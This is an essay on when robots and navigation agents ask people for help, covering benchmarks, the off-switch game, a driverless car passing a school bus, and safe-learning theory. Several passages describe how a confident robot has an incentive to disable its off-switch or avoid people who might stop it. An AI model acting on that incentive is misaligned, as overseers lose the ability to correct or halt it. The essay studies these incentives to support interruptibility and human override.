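Half of the instructions have a real target, so an agent that guessed at random once it was in the room would be right about 50% of the time, and the best navigator was right only two times in three. ROAM did better than DUET mostly because it reached the right room more often, although it also searched more of the room. These are old models, and current ones would probably do much better.

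Su and colleagues rank the navigators by a composite score, REV-SPL. An episode earns credit only if the navigator reaches the room and judges correctly. The credit is then

C · min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p)

where C is the share of the room's objects that came into view, p is the length of the navigator's search and ℓ is the length of a reference search. A search half as long as the reference loses half the credit, and so does one twice as long. This discourages a navigator from glancing round the door and giving up. But it also penalises one that spots a real target from the doorway and rightly stops, which helps to explain why the best score was only 6.1%.

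The false alarms are more useful for design. When ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly declared an existing target missing, it had failed to reach the right room in 55.7% of cases. Another 31.0% were perception errors, and the rest came from poor exploration. A user can't tell from a bare "not found" that the navigator was in the wrong room. If it adds a photograph and says "I looked in this room and there's no stool", the user can see that it searched the pantry by mistake. Su and colleagues' navigators just end the episode, and the team leaves asking for clarification to future work.

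Newer models also tend to act on requests they should question. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested robot planners on 6,069 instructions that they should not carry out as stated, each with a photograph of the scene. Some instructions named a missing object, some could refer to several objects, and others were physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back on 39.0% of them, the best result without special prompting. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, held back on 16.5%.

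With better prompting, the second figure rose to 93.6%. The model could evidently recognise most of these problems but didn't check for them by default. All 6,069 instructions call for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. A designer who adopts such a prompt should also measure how often the robot then refuses ordinary requests.

### What deferring is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the theoretical case for deferring. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

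A person who judges correctly permits the action exactly when U is positive. The three choices are then worth:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both alternatives:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a robot could save time by cutting through a bedroom. The shortcut is worth +10 if the room is empty and −20 if a baby is asleep there. The robot thinks the room is empty with probability 0.6. Taking the shortcut without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a parent is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the parent stops the robot whenever the baby is there.

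Now let the parent be wrong with probability *e*, whichever answer is correct, and let the question cost *c*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 − c = 6 − 14e − c

If the parent is wrong 10% of the time and asking carries a penalty of 1, the expected value of asking is 3.6, so the robot should still ask. Even with no penalty for asking, deferring is worse than doing nothing once the parent is wrong more than 43% of the time.

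A more confident robot has much less reason to ask. The table compares the first robot with one that is 95% sure the room is empty.

| Robot's belief that the room is empty | Act | Defer, parent always right | Defer, 10% errors | Defer, 10% errors and a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 7.45 |

With a parent who is wrong 10% of the time, the second robot calculates that it should act without asking, even if asking carries no penalty. That is the right decision if its 95% confidence that the room is empty is justified. But if the room is really empty only 60% of the time, the robot gets −2 on average by acting, when asking would have given it 4.6. Because the calculation uses the robot's own belief, the robot that most needs correcting also calculates the least benefit from asking. Trinh and colleagues' agent had this problem, even though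 it never did the calculation explicitly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one isn't much use. Their model assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U another way, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning U, and then deciding for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result, that when people judge imperfectly, a robot with no uncertainty about what they want will disable the switch.

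### When the answer is wrong

The off-switch paper treats human error more gently than the example above. It assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and that they permit an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the parent would wrongly stop the harmless short cut 12% of the time but let the robot wake the baby only 2% of the time. Deferring would be worth about 5.1.

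Real mistakes don't always follow this pattern. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin, Texas. A driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

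In this case the trigger worked and the question was clear. The car was right to wait, but the wrong answer made it resume. When waiting is safe and has few downsides, an agent should need more evidence to resume than to stay put. For example, it could ask for a second opinion if the answer conflicts with its own camera data. If two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, but two people watching the same poor video will often make the same mistake.

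An agent can also learn to trust a helper too much. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit places in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it because doing so was always a good way to earn rewards. The researchers then introduced a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order, and the agent followed that one too. A navigator trained only with an honest, well-informed helper could learn the same habit.

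### A guarantee, and its assumptions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask whether an agent can learn a job in which one mistake may be irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. Every action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes these chances. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is their product:

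μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A 0.1% risk at each step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the rate at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows, so that the agent eventually manages by itself.

This requires some way of carrying advice from one situation to another. They assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action for a similar situation x′ is nearly as safe in the present situation x as the mentor's action for x itself:

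|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L limits how fast the advice loses its value with distance.

Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another. An agent that asks too rarely gets no advice in most regions and has to guess.

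The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's way of acting also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For some classes, the situations must also be spread out rather than chosen one by one by an adversary. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer. At other times it picks a policy by weight, but it asks first unless the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. The regret is then at most of the order

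(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

where d measures the complexity of the class, σ how spread out the situations are, and n the number of features that describe a situation. The ask rate shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), multiplied by similar factors.

Regret and the ask rate both approach zero, but very slowly when the number of features, n, is large. Over a million steps with one feature, the powers of T are 0.01 for regret and 0.10 for the ask rate. With ten features they are 0.52 and 0.72, before the other factors make them larger. A camera image takes far more than ten features to describe, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't give a practical ask rate for a robot.

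*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor. To show why an agent needs help, the paper gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without prior knowledge can't tell which is which, and trying one to find out could leave it with low reward permanently.

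Part of this method would fail in the case of the missed coin. If the agent measured similarity with an internal summary that omits the coin, a level with a coin in the middle would look the same as one without, so the coin would not prompt the agent to ask for help. The agent would still ask the mentor its random questions, because those don't depend on what it notices. Random asking may also be the easiest part of the algorithm to copy, and it did surprisingly well in both sets of game experiments.

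### Asking and being interrupted

An agent that asks for help decides for itself whether to involve a person, unlike an agent that a person can interrupt. This difference matters most when the agent is confidently wrong. Anyone watching the CoinRun agent could have seen it jump over the coin, but the agent didn't signal that anyone should look.

An agent's own trigger for asking for help can't replace a person's power to stop the agent. Suppose the trigger catches 60% of serious mistakes and a person watching independently would catch half of the rest. Together they miss 20% of serious mistakes, but if the person looks only when the agent asks, they miss 40%.

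In the off-switch game, a sufficiently confident robot has an incentive to disable its switch when it expects the person to make mistakes, which is a reason not to leave the power to stop the agent to the agent's own judgment. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the incentive to avoid being overridden arises from whatever goal the agent actually acquired, even if the designer specified a harmless one. On a physical robot, the stop button should cut power to the wheels without going through the route-planning software.

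A navigator may also learn to avoid people who tend to stop it if training counts a stopped episode as a failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on *safely interruptible agents*, which treats an interruption as a forced change of policy. Under certain conditions, some learning methods can then still find the best policy for the original task, as if nobody had interfered.

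Interruption works only if someone is paying attention, and few people will watch a household robot all day. A separate program could message the user at random moments with a photograph, the robot's current destination, and a stop button. Because the timing would not depend on the robot's confidence, these messages could catch a mistake that the robot would never have asked about.
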